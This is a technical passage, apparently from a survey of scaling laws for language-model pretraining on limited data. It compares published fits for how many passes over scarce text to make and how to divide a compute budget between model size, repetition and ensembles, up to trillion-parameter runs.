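Here E includes the size term, τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one, and γ sets a penalty for giving the scarce text a large share of the training data. The plentiful text counts in full, so the number of effective tokens keeps growing after the scarce text's contribution has reached its maximum.

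The formula models the benefit of the English data better than it models overfitting. With h fixed, both parts of D_eff grow throughout training, so the predicted loss always falls, but the measured German loss rose late in training when the share of German was high.

The team fitted the law to the first half of each set of runs and predicted the second half. It explained 95 percent of the variation in loss for German and 88 percent for mathematics, while a law that counts repeated tokens as fresh explained 78 percent for both. This score gives more weight to runs with heavy repetition. When the team predicted the largest model from smaller ones, the law explained only 65 and 73 percent, barely better than the 59 and 71 percent for the law that counts repeated tokens as fresh. The law is therefore more useful for extending a run of known size than for planning a larger model.

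The law's recommended share of scarce text is also inefficient. At the median, a run with the best share reached the same loss with 26 percent fewer tokens.

Loosening a quality filter can be better than repeating the best text. In the experiments, a model whose scarce text came from the top 10 percent of web pages by quality, excluding the top 1 percent, reached a loss of 2.33 after 30 billion training tokens. A model whose scarce text came only from the top 1 percent, about 26 million tokens, reached 2.80. A developer with two scarce sources can also set the number of passes separately for each. Training with the law's predicted 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over scientific papers gave a lower average loss than the best mixture in which each source's share was proportional to its size.

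### How the best count changes with model size

Sedova and colleagues took their best repetition counts from checkpoints along shared runs. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) instead trained a separate model to completion for every count. Their scarce corpus held 100 million tokens and made up 80 percent of the training stream. The rest was web text, so extra passes over the corpus also added web text.

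Larger models usually did best with fewer passes over the data. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best number of passes was 48 for a model of 35 million parameters, 32 for 50 million and 24 for 80 million. On a corpus of formal mathematics and code, a model of 520 million parameters did better with 8 passes than with 16 by about 0.5 nats. Eight passes did better in all 12 pairs of runs with different random seeds.

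Reusing a small model's best count can therefore raise a larger model's loss substantially, so the team used small runs to shortlist counts for the larger model. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they measured the gap between each count's loss and the best loss. They fitted a straight line to this gap against the logarithm of model size, extended the line to the target size, and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. On medical papers and court opinions, the shortlist contained the best of the seven tested counts at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Reusing the 80-million-parameter model's choice at 520 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on the medical papers and 2.49 on the court opinions. By their estimate, the small runs and the shortlist together would take 66 percent less compute than trying all seven counts at 520 million.

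A shortlist of pass counts is more reliable than the single count that the team's simplest formula predicts. In that formula, the best count falls as N^(−2/3), about as fast as under Lovelace's penalty. On the mathematics and code corpus, it predicted 4 passes at 520 million parameters, but 8 did better. All the runs used a weight decay of 0.1, and larger models would probably tolerate more passes with stronger weight decay.

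Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that the best repetition count rose mildly with model size. Wang and Kanamori saw it fall because they kept the scarce corpus at 100 million tokens, so larger models had less text per parameter. Li's team increased the training tokens in proportion to model size, at more than 100 per parameter, and the scarce text grew with them. When they held the amount of training data fixed, the best count also fell with model size.

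Chai and Xiong offer an explanation. In their runs, the penalty for repeating a token depended on R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of model parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The same quantity appears in the simplest form of Lovelace's penalty. On a fixed corpus it grows with the model, so a larger model should make fewer passes. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays constant and this reason to make fewer passes disappears.

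The Compute-Data law predicts that the ceiling falls by 25 percent each time model size doubles at a fixed ratio, and Lovelace's law predicts that the best count falls by 19 percent. Li's result contradicts both, but it comes from mixtures, and the correlation with model size was only 0.40.

The type of text mattered much more. Mathematics did best with about five passes, and Wikipedia, code and medical text with fewer. Across settings, the best number of passes had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss a model reached on that type of text. That number hardly depended on whether the unique scarce text was a fortieth or a tenth of the training tokens.

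Li and colleagues therefore suggest finding the count with a smaller model at the same number of tokens per parameter. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) point out that short trial runs often repeat the scarce text fewer times than the full run will, so the best mixture in the trial may not be the best for the full run. The remedy is to shrink every source in the trial until the scarce text repeats as often as in the full run.

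### Diffusion models on repeated text

In Prabhudesai's runs, diffusion language models had a much higher ceiling than ordinary ones. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted a law to more than 20,000 runs of such models. (The paper gives three different totals, from 21,345 to 24,000.) In single-pass training, diffusion models needed two to five times as many tokens as ordinary models for the same compute. With repetition, their loss first fell and then rose, and the law has to describe both stages:

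L = A/N^α + B/D_eff^β, with D_eff = U(1 + R)^1.49 × e^(−(R/S)^0.40) and S = 254 × U^0.39/N^0.55

The power of 1 + R represents learning from repetition, and the exponential represents overfitting. With more unique text, S is larger and overfitting starts later, while a larger model overfits sooner. The law predicts the lowest loss after about 1,100 passes for a 10-billion-parameter model and a trillion unique tokens, and after 430 passes for a 400-million-parameter model and a billion unique tokens.

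These numbers are not a safe guide to training. The exponent of 1.49 implies that two passes over the trillion tokens are worth 2.2 trillion tokens of fresh text, more than the 2 trillion the model processes. The fitted floor E is negligible, and the predicted loss after 1,100 passes is about 0.7 nats, whereas the team's own single-pass law has a floor of 2.41. Ni and colleagues warn that such low losses may be unattainable, and that their fit tends to overestimate the best number of passes and underestimate the best model size.

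They also note that some long runs showed double descent, which the law cannot represent, so they cut off the second peak before fitting. Corpus size and model size each shift the best number of passes in the same direction as in Lovelace's law for ordinary models.

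## Dividing compute between a larger model and more passes

The laws described so far predict a run's loss given its model size and number of passes. A developer with a fixed corpus and a compute budget has to choose both, and the laws imply conflicting choices.

### Stating the problem

With U unique tokens and C operations, the developer wants the values of N and R that give the lowest

L(N, U, R), subject to 6NU(1 + R) = C

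Only one choice is free, because the number of passes fixes the model size:

N = C/[6U(1 + R)]

For each number of passes, Lovelace and colleagues calculate the model size that uses up the compute budget, then choose the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

At the best split, one percent more parameters lowers the loss as much as one percent more passes, since each uses one percent more compute. If V is the overfitting penalty in Lovelace's four-constant law, this means

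αA/N^α − κV = βB/[U(1 + R)]^β − δV(1 + R)/R

Without V, this is the Chinchilla condition with repeated tokens counted as fresh. The penalty lowers the value of both parameters and passes, but it lowers the value of passes more, since on FineWeb κ is 1.345 and δ(1 + R)/R is always above 1.675. It therefore moves compute toward a larger model and fewer passes.

The one-constant version of the penalty has much less effect on the split. Replacing N in it gives

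P × C/(6U²) × R/(1 + R)

For a given corpus and budget, only the last factor depends on how compute is split between model size and passes, and it increases only slightly, from 0.80 at five passes to 0.94 at sixteen. A penalty like this can add a lot to the predicted loss and still barely change the best choice of N and R.

### Four fits, one budget

The table applies four published fits to the same corpus of 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget of 10^19 operations. The middle column uses only each fit's one-pass constants and counts repeated tokens as fresh. The last column adds the terms for reuse.

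| Fit | Best split, repeats counted as fresh | Best split with the reuse terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff's formula, 2023 constants (C4) | 290 million parameters, 11 passes | 200 million, 16 passes |
| Muennighoff's formula, refitted to FineWeb | 420 million, 8 passes | 550 million, 6 passes |
| Lovelace's penalty law (FineWeb) | 420 million, 8 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| Compute-Data law (Dolma 3) | 130 million, 25 passes | 220 million, 15 passes |

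In three of the four rows, the reuse terms favour a larger model than the baseline alone does. The 2023 constants favour a smaller one because, in that fit, excess parameters lose their value sooner than repeated tokens. The one-pass constants make a bigger difference, since changing them alone moves the best number of passes anywhere from 8 to 25. Part of that spread reflects real differences in corpora, tokenizers and recipes, but a developer who borrows another study's baseline could be wrong by a factor of three even before accounting for reuse.

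Qin and colleagues did not publish a recommendation of this kind, so the last row is only what their constants imply. Their law has no overfitting term and a ceiling that hardly depends on model size, so it favors long runs of small models. Under Lovelace's law, 16 passes at this budget would give a loss 0.10 nats higher than 5 passes.

### Why the 2023 advice reverses

The 2023 advice to increase passes faster than model size as compute grows depends on one-pass constants that Muennighoff and colleagues borrowed from Hoffmann's runs. Both teams trained on C4, but with different tokenizers, preprocessing and training code, and Lovelace and colleagues found that the borrowed constants fit Muennighoff's own one-pass runs poorly. Constants fitted to the 29 one-pass runs in the filtered set did far better. A refit that kept α and β equal did equally well, so the improvement did not come from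 letting them differ.

Lovelace's team then refitted the full formula, with its discounts on repeated tokens and on excess parameters, to all 182 runs.

| Baseline | Variation explained by the one-pass law alone | With both discounts | Ceiling on excess parameters (M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 constants, from Hoffmann's runs | 45% | 77% | 5.31 |
| Refitted to the 29 one-pass runs | 86% | 93% | 3,294 |

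With a ceiling of 3,294, the discount on parameters would matter only for a model thousands of times larger than the compute-optimal size, so the formula in effect discounts only repeated tokens. Its best split of compute has a larger model and fewer passes than the one-pass law alone would give.

The original fit already showed signs of the problem. Adding the two discounts raised the variation explained among one-pass runs from 71 to 76 percent. The discount on repeated tokens has no effect in a one-pass run, so the discount on parameters must have been correcting an error in the baseline.

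The reanalysis removes the evidence that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. It doesn't affect the four-pass rule, which is based on direct comparisons of runs with the same model size. It also doesn't show that extra passes do harm, because the refitted formula still cannot predict a rising loss and its optimal number of passes never falls as compute grows. The advice to use fewer passes as compute grows depends on Lovelace's penalty term.

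The reversal is also smaller than it sounds, because the two formulas adjust different baselines in opposite directions. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their advice at 25 billion unique tokens. At that corpus size, and with the 9.3 × 10^21 operations that their 8.7-billion-parameter runs used, the 2023 baseline gives 8.9 billion parameters and 7 passes, and the full 2023 formula gives 6.6 billion and 9. The constants that Lovelace's team fitted to a slightly different selection of the C4 runs give 5.5 billion parameters and 11 passes for the baseline, and 6.2 billion and 10 for the full formula. The two full formulas therefore give nearly the same run.

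The choice between the two splits matters little at this scale. Within each set of constants, their predicted losses differ by at most 0.002 nats, far less than the chance differences between repeat runs, so comparing one pair of runs could not settle which advice is right.

### Training what each law recommends

A law that fits past runs well can still lead to a poor configuration. Lovelace and colleagues therefore solved three laws for the best model size and number of passes at three combinations of corpus and compute, then trained the nine resulting models and compared them. The table gives the held-out loss in nats and as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The last column gives the average error on 19 language tasks in bits per byte, where lower is better.

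| Unique tokens and compute | Law | Model and passes | Perplexity | Loss | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 | One-pass law | 280 million, 12 | 25.31 | 3.23 | 1.52 |
| | Muennighoff's formula | 500 million, 7 | 23.91 | 3.17 | 1.50 |
| | Lovelace's penalty | 700 million, 5 | 22.90 | 3.13 | 1.45 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 | One-pass law | 390 million, 8 | 18.95 | 2.94 | 1.35 |
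| | Muennighoff's formula | 550 million, 6 | 18.65 | 2.93 | 1.36 |
| | Lovelace's penalty | 700 million, 5 | 18.48 | 2.92 | 1.30 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 | One-pass law | 700 million, 10 | 20.44 | 3.02 | 1.38 |
| | Muennighoff's formula | 950 million, 7 | 19.34 | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| | Lovelace's penalty | 2.2 billion, 3 | 17.73 | 2.88 | 1.34 |

The penalty law's choice had the lowest loss every time, beating Muennighoff's formula by 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09 nats. In the middle row, the three models used slightly different amounts of compute because the team rounded model sizes and pass counts. The penalty law's model used about 11 percent more than the one-pass law's model. Under the fitted law, that extra compute lowers the loss by less than 0.003 nats, so it explains little of the 0.025-nat gap between the two.

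The lead on the language tasks is less certain. Lovelace's team trained the 700-million-parameter models a second time for its weight-decay experiments. On 500 million tokens the loss hardly changed, but the task error rose from 1.30 to 1.36, which eliminates the lead over the other two laws. On 250 million tokens the error rose from 1.45 to 1.47, still the lowest of the three. Differences of 0.05 between single runs are therefore weak evidence of which configuration is better at the tasks.

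The configurations listed for Muennighoff's formula match its refit to FineWeb, in which the discount on parameters has again vanished, so the test did not include the small model and 16 passes that the 2023 constants would recommend. Both rivals also chose smaller models than the penalty law did, so the test shows that moving toward larger models helped, but not how large the model should be.

### When to stop adding compute

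Lovelace's law differs most from the others at high compute. It predicts that the best number of passes first rises and then falls as the budget grows, so that beyond the peak, extra compute should go to ever larger models trained for fewer passes. This is why, in the weight-decay experiments on 250 million tokens, the best number of passes it predicted at the ordinary weight decay of 0.1 fell from 6 to 2 as the budget grew.

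This advice assumes that the developer has to use the whole compute budget. On 500 million tokens, the lowest loss predicted by the fitted constants is 2.89 nats, with about 900 million parameters, four or five passes and 1.2 × 10^19 operations. Using more compute than that raises the predicted loss however it is split, though a large model with few passes raises it least. A developer with a larger budget would do better to treat C as an upper limit and leave the excess unused, or to change the recipe.

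Measured loss began to rise at a somewhat larger compute budget than the penalty law predicted. The runs chosen using the law on 500 million tokens reached losses of 2.92 at 10^19 operations, 2.88 at 2 × 10^19 and 2.90 at 3 × 10^19, compared with predictions of 2.89, 2.92 and 2.95. The last run trained a model with 5 billion parameters for two passes. The law correctly predicted that more compute eventually raises the loss, but it overestimated the harm for models larger than 500 million parameters, the largest size in its runs with repeated data.

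Chai and Xiong also found a point at which compute stops helping. Using their one-pass fit and a penalty that depends on R × N/U, they calculated the best split at each budget for models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. Up to the lowest loss, the best run processed between 16 and 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, against about 25 for fresh text. If that ratio stays at a constant τ, then C = 6τN², so

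N = √(C/6τ) and 1 + R = √(τC/6)/U

Model size and passes both grow roughly as the square root of compute. With 500 million unique tokens, the loss stopped improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. With a billion, it stopped improving at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. Ignoring the penalty would have led to a model up to a fifth smaller, trained for more passes, but would have raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. This is consistent with the calculation using the one-constant penalty.

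For 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong and Lovelace's team both find that about five passes work best, but their best model sizes differ by a factor of five. Their training recipes explain some of the difference, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Chai and Xiong also excluded runs that processed fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, and Lovelace's best configurations all fall below that threshold. Chai and Xiong suggest that any further gains on a fixed corpus would come from that region, with larger models and fewer passes.

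### Raising size, passes and ensemble members together

Vegesna and colleagues disagree that the number of passes should eventually fall. In their law, the best model size, number of passes and number of ensemble members all grow with compute. They argue that earlier laws predict a rising loss because those laws hold weight decay fixed, whereas they increase weight decay with model size and passes.

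Lovelace's runs partly support them. Over the same range of budgets, the recommendation fell from 6 passes to 2 at a weight decay of 0.1 but stayed at 6 at a weight decay of 1.0, where the loss kept falling. The shift toward fewer passes therefore depends on the training recipe, although the stronger weight decay only held the number of passes steady and did not raise it. Vegesna's team reports that its loss keeps falling with compute on fixed data while older recipes get worse. This supports the combination of tuned settings and ensembling, but does not isolate the effect of how compute is split between model size and passes.

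Results from Yang and colleagues help explain why part of the compute budget should go to ensemble members. They trained models on 100 million tokens without weight decay and stopped each one at its best point. The loss above a fitted floor of 1.25 nats fell only as N^(−0.024), where N is model size, so making a model ten times larger removes about 5 percent of that excess. Ensembles of four models had almost the same fitted exponent, but their whole curve was about 0.15 nats lower.

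### The compute-data path at a fixed model size

Some developers have already chosen a model size, perhaps because of the cost of running it, but can still buy compute or collect text. Qin and colleagues plot the loss of a 30-million-parameter model against compute and unique tokens. Runs with a single pass lie along one line on this surface, because compute rises with the amount of text. Repeating text makes the rest of the surface reachable, because it adds compute without adding unique tokens.

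Starting from the low-compute, low-data corner, the path along which the loss falls fastest first goes almost entirely toward more compute, then toward compute and text in equal proportion, and finally toward text. The Compute-Data law predicts a path close to the measured one, and the same comparison for a 370-million-parameter model gave similar agreement.

A calculation with the fitted constants shows why the direction changes. For the 30-million-parameter model with 600 million unique tokens, the ceiling R* is 13.6.

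| Passes | Effective tokens | Increase from doubling compute | Increase from doubling the corpus at the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 billion | 75% | 6% |
| 16 | 6.1 billion | 31% | 20% |
| 32 | 7.9 billion | 10% | 34% |

At one pass, new text has no value without new compute, because the model would never train on it. After four passes, replacing half of the repeats with new text changes little, because each repeated token is still worth nearly as much as a new one. After 32 passes, further repetition adds almost nothing, and new text is worth three times as much as compute.

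Qin's team calls this path a Pareto frontier, meaning that a developer cannot reach the same loss with less of one resource without using more of the other. Steepest descent does not guarantee that. On logarithmic axes, for example, it gives equal weight to doubling compute and doubling text, so a developer for whom text costs much more than compute should make more passes than the path suggests. The path also leaves out model size, which the developer may be able to change.

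### When text has a price

Bryant and Liu, in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add prices to the problem and let all the quantities vary. Let q be the price of a unique token and s the price of an operation. With D = U(1 + R) tokens processed, the total cost is

qU + 6sND

At the lowest loss for a given budget, the last dollar spent on a larger model, on more text or on longer training lowers the loss by the same amount. One percent more parameters and one percent more training tokens cost the same, so they must lower the loss equally. The reduction in loss from one percent more unique text, divided by the reduction from one percent more parameters, must equal spending on text divided by spending on compute. Under their law, there is a single best way to minimize loss for a given budget, and a single best way to reach a target loss at the lowest cost.

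Bryant and Liu illustrate this with a budget that would buy about 10^22 operations. The first column gives the price of a token as the number of operations the same money would buy. At 10^10, a token costs as much as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it once.

| Price of a token, in operations | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Loss | Share of budget spent on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
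| 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10^10 (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10^12 (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10^13 (expert-written or simulated) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

Under any of the laws, it is plausible that expensive text calls for a smaller corpus, more passes and a smaller model. The pass counts are not usable as targets, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration instead of fitting them, and in their law only cost limits repetition. A developer with expensive text could keep the cost equation and replace the loss formula with one that penalizes repetition.

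### A procedure for choosing N and R

The evidence supports a procedure built on the developer's own small runs, with borrowed constants used at most to design the first experiments.

1. Train one-pass models across a wide range of sizes and corpus sizes, with the recipe planned for the large run, and fit the baseline to those runs alone. It should explain about 99 percent of their variation, as Lovelace's and the refitted C4 baselines did.
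2. Train repeated runs that include models large enough to overfit, and keep the runs that end badly. Fit a law in which the loss can rise, and do this separately for each weight decay under consideration.
3. For each number of passes, set N to C/[6U(1 + R)], reject sizes that are impractical and calculate the loss. Repeat this for smaller budgets too. If a smaller budget gives a lower loss, use the smaller budget.
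4. Among splits with nearly the same predicted loss, choose the smallest model, because it is the cheapest to run. In the example with 500 million tokens and 10^19 operations, Lovelace's law separates five passes from six by only 0.004 nats, and the six-pass model is a sixth smaller.
5. Train the chosen configuration and its two neighbours, one with more passes and one with fewer, at a reduced scale. Give every run a learning-rate schedule that ends with the run.

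If the reduced-scale trial in the last step shrinks the model but keeps the full corpus, the best number of passes it finds will be too high for the large model. Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion, roughly as the square root of tokens per parameter, or threefold for each tenfold increase in size. Yang's runs show a 2.1-fold fall per tenfold increase, and Lovelace's one-constant formula implies a fivefold fall. Shrinking the corpus along with the model avoids most of this error. When Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter of CommonCrawl text, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On program code it fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

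Several results should make a developer doubt the choice:

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss keeps rising while training loss falls | Too many passes for this model and weight decay | Make fewer passes or strengthen weight decay |
| A model twice the size with half the passes has a lower loss | The model is too small | Move toward the larger model until the gain stops |
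| More compute along the recommended path does not lower the loss | This recipe has got what it can from the corpus | Stop, add ensemble members, or find more text |
| Reuse terms improve the fit to one-pass runs | The baseline is wrong and the reuse terms are correcting it | Refit the baseline before using the advice |
| Dropping a few runs changes the recommended size greatly | The runs do not determine the constants | Add runs with more varied tokens per parameter |
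| The recommended model is larger than any repeated run in the fit | The penalty is an extrapolation | Train one run near that size first |

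## Applying the laws to frontier-size runs

A laboratory planning a trillion-parameter run cannot first train a trial model close to that size, so it has to extrapolate from smaller ones. Muennighoff's team fitted its law to models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, Lovelace's to models of up to 1 billion, and Qin's to models of up to 600 million. At a trillion parameters, these laws give conflicting predictions about whether a second pass over the corpus helps at all.

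### The supply of text and the growth of compute

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate of the stock of public text written by people, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the pace of the time. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on and includes an allowance for training on the same text several times, so it already assumes something about how much reuse helps. If the allowance is threefold, for instance, the stock of unique text is only 100 trillion tokens.

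Compute grows much faster than text. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Under Besiroglu's constants, a developer who keeps the compute-optimal split needs 2.2 times as much text for each fivefold increase in compute. Starting from 20 trillion tokens, that developer would need 100 trillion after two years and 300 trillion after about three and a half.

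Recent runs may be smaller than this trend suggests. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so fivefold annual growth would give about 5 × 10^27 in 2026. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations each, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the largest runs and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

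Developers may also use far more text than the compute-optimal ratio calls for. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are over-trained by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At that upper limit, 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 180 trillion tokens. Text would then become scarce years earlier than the compute-optimal calculation implies.

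The next table shows how a text shortage would affect a developer who starts with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens and multiplies compute by five each year. It uses the one-pass law with Besiroglu's constants. In the last column, the developer trains on the same 20 trillion tokens once and uses all the extra compute for a larger model.

| Years | Compute (operations) | Fresh tokens needed | Loss above the floor with fresh text | Loss above the floor with 20 trillion tokens |
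|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 20 trillion | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 3 × 10^27 | 96 trillion | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 210 trillion | 0.026 | 0.034 |

The shortage raises the loss by about 0.001 nats after one year and 0.009 after three. These figures are probably too low, because the additive law understates how much a large model gains from more text. The last row is also for a model with 125 trillion parameters and 0.16 tokens per parameter, well outside the range where the law is reliable.

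### A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens

One pass of a trillion-parameter model over 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than McCandlish's figure. A second pass doubles that. With the compute for two passes, the developer could instead train a model twice as large for one pass.

Under the Compute-Data law, the saturation ceiling for this run is

log R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × log 20 − 0.41 × log(10^12) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 11.33 = −1.66

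so R* is 0.19. However many times the model reads the corpus, reuse can add no more than 3.8 trillion fresh tokens would. The second pass alone supplies more than 99 percent of that.

Under a fixed discount, the ceiling is the same for a trillion-parameter model as for a small one. In most fits that apply the discount only to tokens, the ceiling is about 8 to 24 corpora, or 160 to 480 trillion fresh tokens here. At the upper end, reusing 20 trillion tokens would be worth more than the entire stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. The fixed discount makes reuse worth 40 to 125 times as much as the Compute-Data law does.

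Lovelace's penalty law gives two different answers, depending on the version. In both, the second pass lowers the data term by about 0.003 nats. In the four-constant version it also adds a penalty of

3.271 × 10^−7 × (10^12/(2 × 10^13)^0.6355)^1.345 = 0.019 nats

so the second pass does about seven times as much harm as good. In the one-constant version the penalty is 0.0231 × 0.05, or 0.001 nats, and the second pass still helps slightly.

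The table compares these results. Each row uses the baseline constants from the same fit, and a negative number means a lower loss.

| Law and fit | Data term after one pass | Effect of a second pass | Effect of unlimited passes | Effect of doubling the model instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-Data law (Dolma 3) | 0.027 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.015 |
| Fixed discount, R* = 15.4 (C4, 2023 constants) | 0.030 | −0.006 | −0.019 | −0.006 |
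| Fixed discount, R* = 7.8 (FineWeb) | 0.010 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.010 |
| Penalty, one constant (FineWeb) | 0.010 | −0.001 | Loss rises after about 2.6 passes | −0.010 |
| Penalty, four constants (FineWeb) | 0.010 | +0.017 | Loss rises almost at once | −0.010 |

In four of the five rows, a larger model is a better use of the compute than a second pass, usually by a wide margin. The two are about equal in the fit with the 2023 constants, but Lovelace's team found that this fit's baseline describes Muennighoff's own one-pass runs poorly. The advantage of a larger model is thus the most consistent result of the extrapolation, although the extrapolation doesn't account for the cost of running a two-trillion-parameter model afterwards.

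All the effects are small in absolute terms because little reducible loss remains. The size and data terms add up to between 0.06 and 0.11 nats in every fit, compared with 0.71 nats for the 937-million-parameter example. Small differences in loss can still matter at this scale. On OpenAI's test of its base models, loss fell by only about 0.02 nats a year between 2022 and early 2026.

### Why the extrapolations come apart

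The one-constant and four-constant versions of Lovelace's penalty differ by about 50 percent for a model of 250 million parameters that makes eight passes over 200 million tokens. At a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, they differ by a factor of 17. The one-constant penalty depends only on N/U and the number of passes, so it stays the same when model and corpus grow in proportion. The four-constant penalty depends on N/U^0.6355, so it grows roughly as the square root of model size when tokens per parameter stay fixed. Because the data term also shrinks, under the four-constant penalty a second pass at 20 tokens per parameter goes from helping to hurting at about 115 billion parameters.

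The extra flexibility improved the fit on Lovelace's grid, but the repeated runs there had at most 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. The trillion-parameter example has 2,000 times as many parameters and 25,000 times as many unique tokens as those maximums, and more tokens per parameter than any of those runs. A small error in γ hardly matters within the grid but changes the penalty severalfold this far outside it.

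The Compute-Data ceiling is similarly sensitive. Rounding in the printed constants alone allows any value between 0.16 and 0.22. The number of outliers dropped matters more. Qin's team got different values of K and σ when it dropped 10 of its worst-fitting runs than when it dropped 30. If ρ stays at −0.42, the ceiling at a trillion parameters is 0.24 with 10 runs dropped and 0.11 with 30 dropped. A second pass would have almost no benefit at either value, so this uncertainty does not change the advice. However, the advice assumes that the ceiling keeps falling as a power of model size. For a model of 600 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the ceiling is 4.0. If it stayed there, unlimited passes would lower the loss of the trillion-parameter model by 0.014 nats instead of 0.002.

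None of these laws was fitted to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, C = 6ND no longer relates the total parameter count to the compute per token, and it is unclear whether the size term and the penalty should each use the total count or the number of parameters active per token.

### Quadrillions of parameters

Vegesna, Baron and their colleagues at Q Labs extrapolate their scaling law, which includes ensembles, to 5 trillion unique tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 250 billion parameters for that corpus. With 10^29 operations, Vegesna and colleagues recommend about 1.7 quadrillion parameters, which is nearly 7,000 times as many and more than 300 for every token. The recommended number keeps growing with compute.

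The 1.7 quadrillion parameters are the total across every model in the ensemble, which probably includes multiple saved versions of the same model. One pass of that many parameters over 5 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, so the compute budget would cover only two passes if each member needed its own training run. But the team says that each model trains for several passes. Including saved versions would reconcile the figures, because they add to the parameter count without adding training compute.

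The recommendation also requires about a thousand times more compute than the 10^26 operations that McCandlish gave as an upper bound for most recent Claude models. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching that level would take more than four years.

Vegesna and colleagues motivate the very large models partly by comparison with people. They estimate that a human brain has about 100 trillion parameters, counting each synapse as one, and learns from about 200 million tokens, or 500,000 parameters per token. This is a reason to explore large models but weak evidence for any particular ratio, since a synapse is not a trained weight in a transformer, and people learn from much besides text. The team's training settings worked when tested at 16 times the fitted compute, which is stronger evidence, but that test did not cover the loss formula that determines the 7,000-fold figure.

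### Testing small runs against larger ones

Qin and colleagues directly tested whether small models can predict larger ones. They fitted the Compute-Data law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.079 in log loss. The withheld runs had 60 million to 600 million parameters, up to 160 tokens per parameter and up to 64 passes over the corpus. They conclude that a developer can fit the law on small models and use it to predict the ceiling at production scale.

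The test supports less than that. The withheld models were 2 to 20 times larger than the largest model in the fit, whereas a trillion-parameter model is about 1,700 times larger than the largest in the whole study. The law predicts a loss of 1.46 for the trillion-parameter model after one pass, and at that loss an error of 0.079 in log loss is about 0.12 nats, more than four times the data term. A law can do well on this test and still badly misestimate how much a second pass lowers the loss, because the test measures the total loss, which is mostly the floor and the size term. A more useful test would be to predict the difference in loss between one pass and several passes of the same model, since errors in those two terms would cancel.

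Muennighoff's largest runs allow a rough version of that comparison. In the experiment behind the four-pass rule, training an 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes over 44 billion tokens instead of one pass over 178 billion raised its loss by only about 0.01 nats. Under the Compute-Data law, this run has a ceiling of 2.4, and its four passes are worth 120 billion fresh tokens. The predicted loss is then 0.04 nats higher than for fresh text with the law's own baseline constants, and 0.025 nats higher with Besiroglu's. The measured gap corresponds to a ceiling of about 6.

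This is evidence that the ceiling falls more slowly than the law projects, at a model size 14 times larger than any in Qin's study. It is not conclusive, because the two teams used different text and tokenizers, and Muennighoff's team trained only one model of this size for each number of passes. The discrepancy is also about as large as the typical spread between repeat runs in their data.

Other tests of extrapolation have given mixed results. Kim's formula closely predicted a model a little over twice the size of any in its fit, while Sedova's mixture law predicted larger models poorly. Above 10^26 operations, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain by a factor of ten even under the one-pass law, which has no term for reuse.

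### Do larger corpora tolerate more reuse?

Yan and colleagues' theory points in the opposite direction from the Compute-Data law. They define an effective reuse rate, the factor by which a corpus would have to grow for one pass over it to match several passes over the original. For linear regression, they prove that this rate at first equals the number of passes and then levels off at a value that grows with dataset size. How fast that value grows depends on the problem.

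One way to see why is to split the error of the trained model into two parts. One part comes from unfinished learning and shrinks with every pass. The other comes from noise in a limited sample, and only more data reduces it. Suppose each pass multiplies the unfinished part by e^(−c), and the noise part is proportional to 1/n for n samples. Further passes stop paying when the two parts are about equal:

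e^(−cK) = 1/n, so K = (log n)/c

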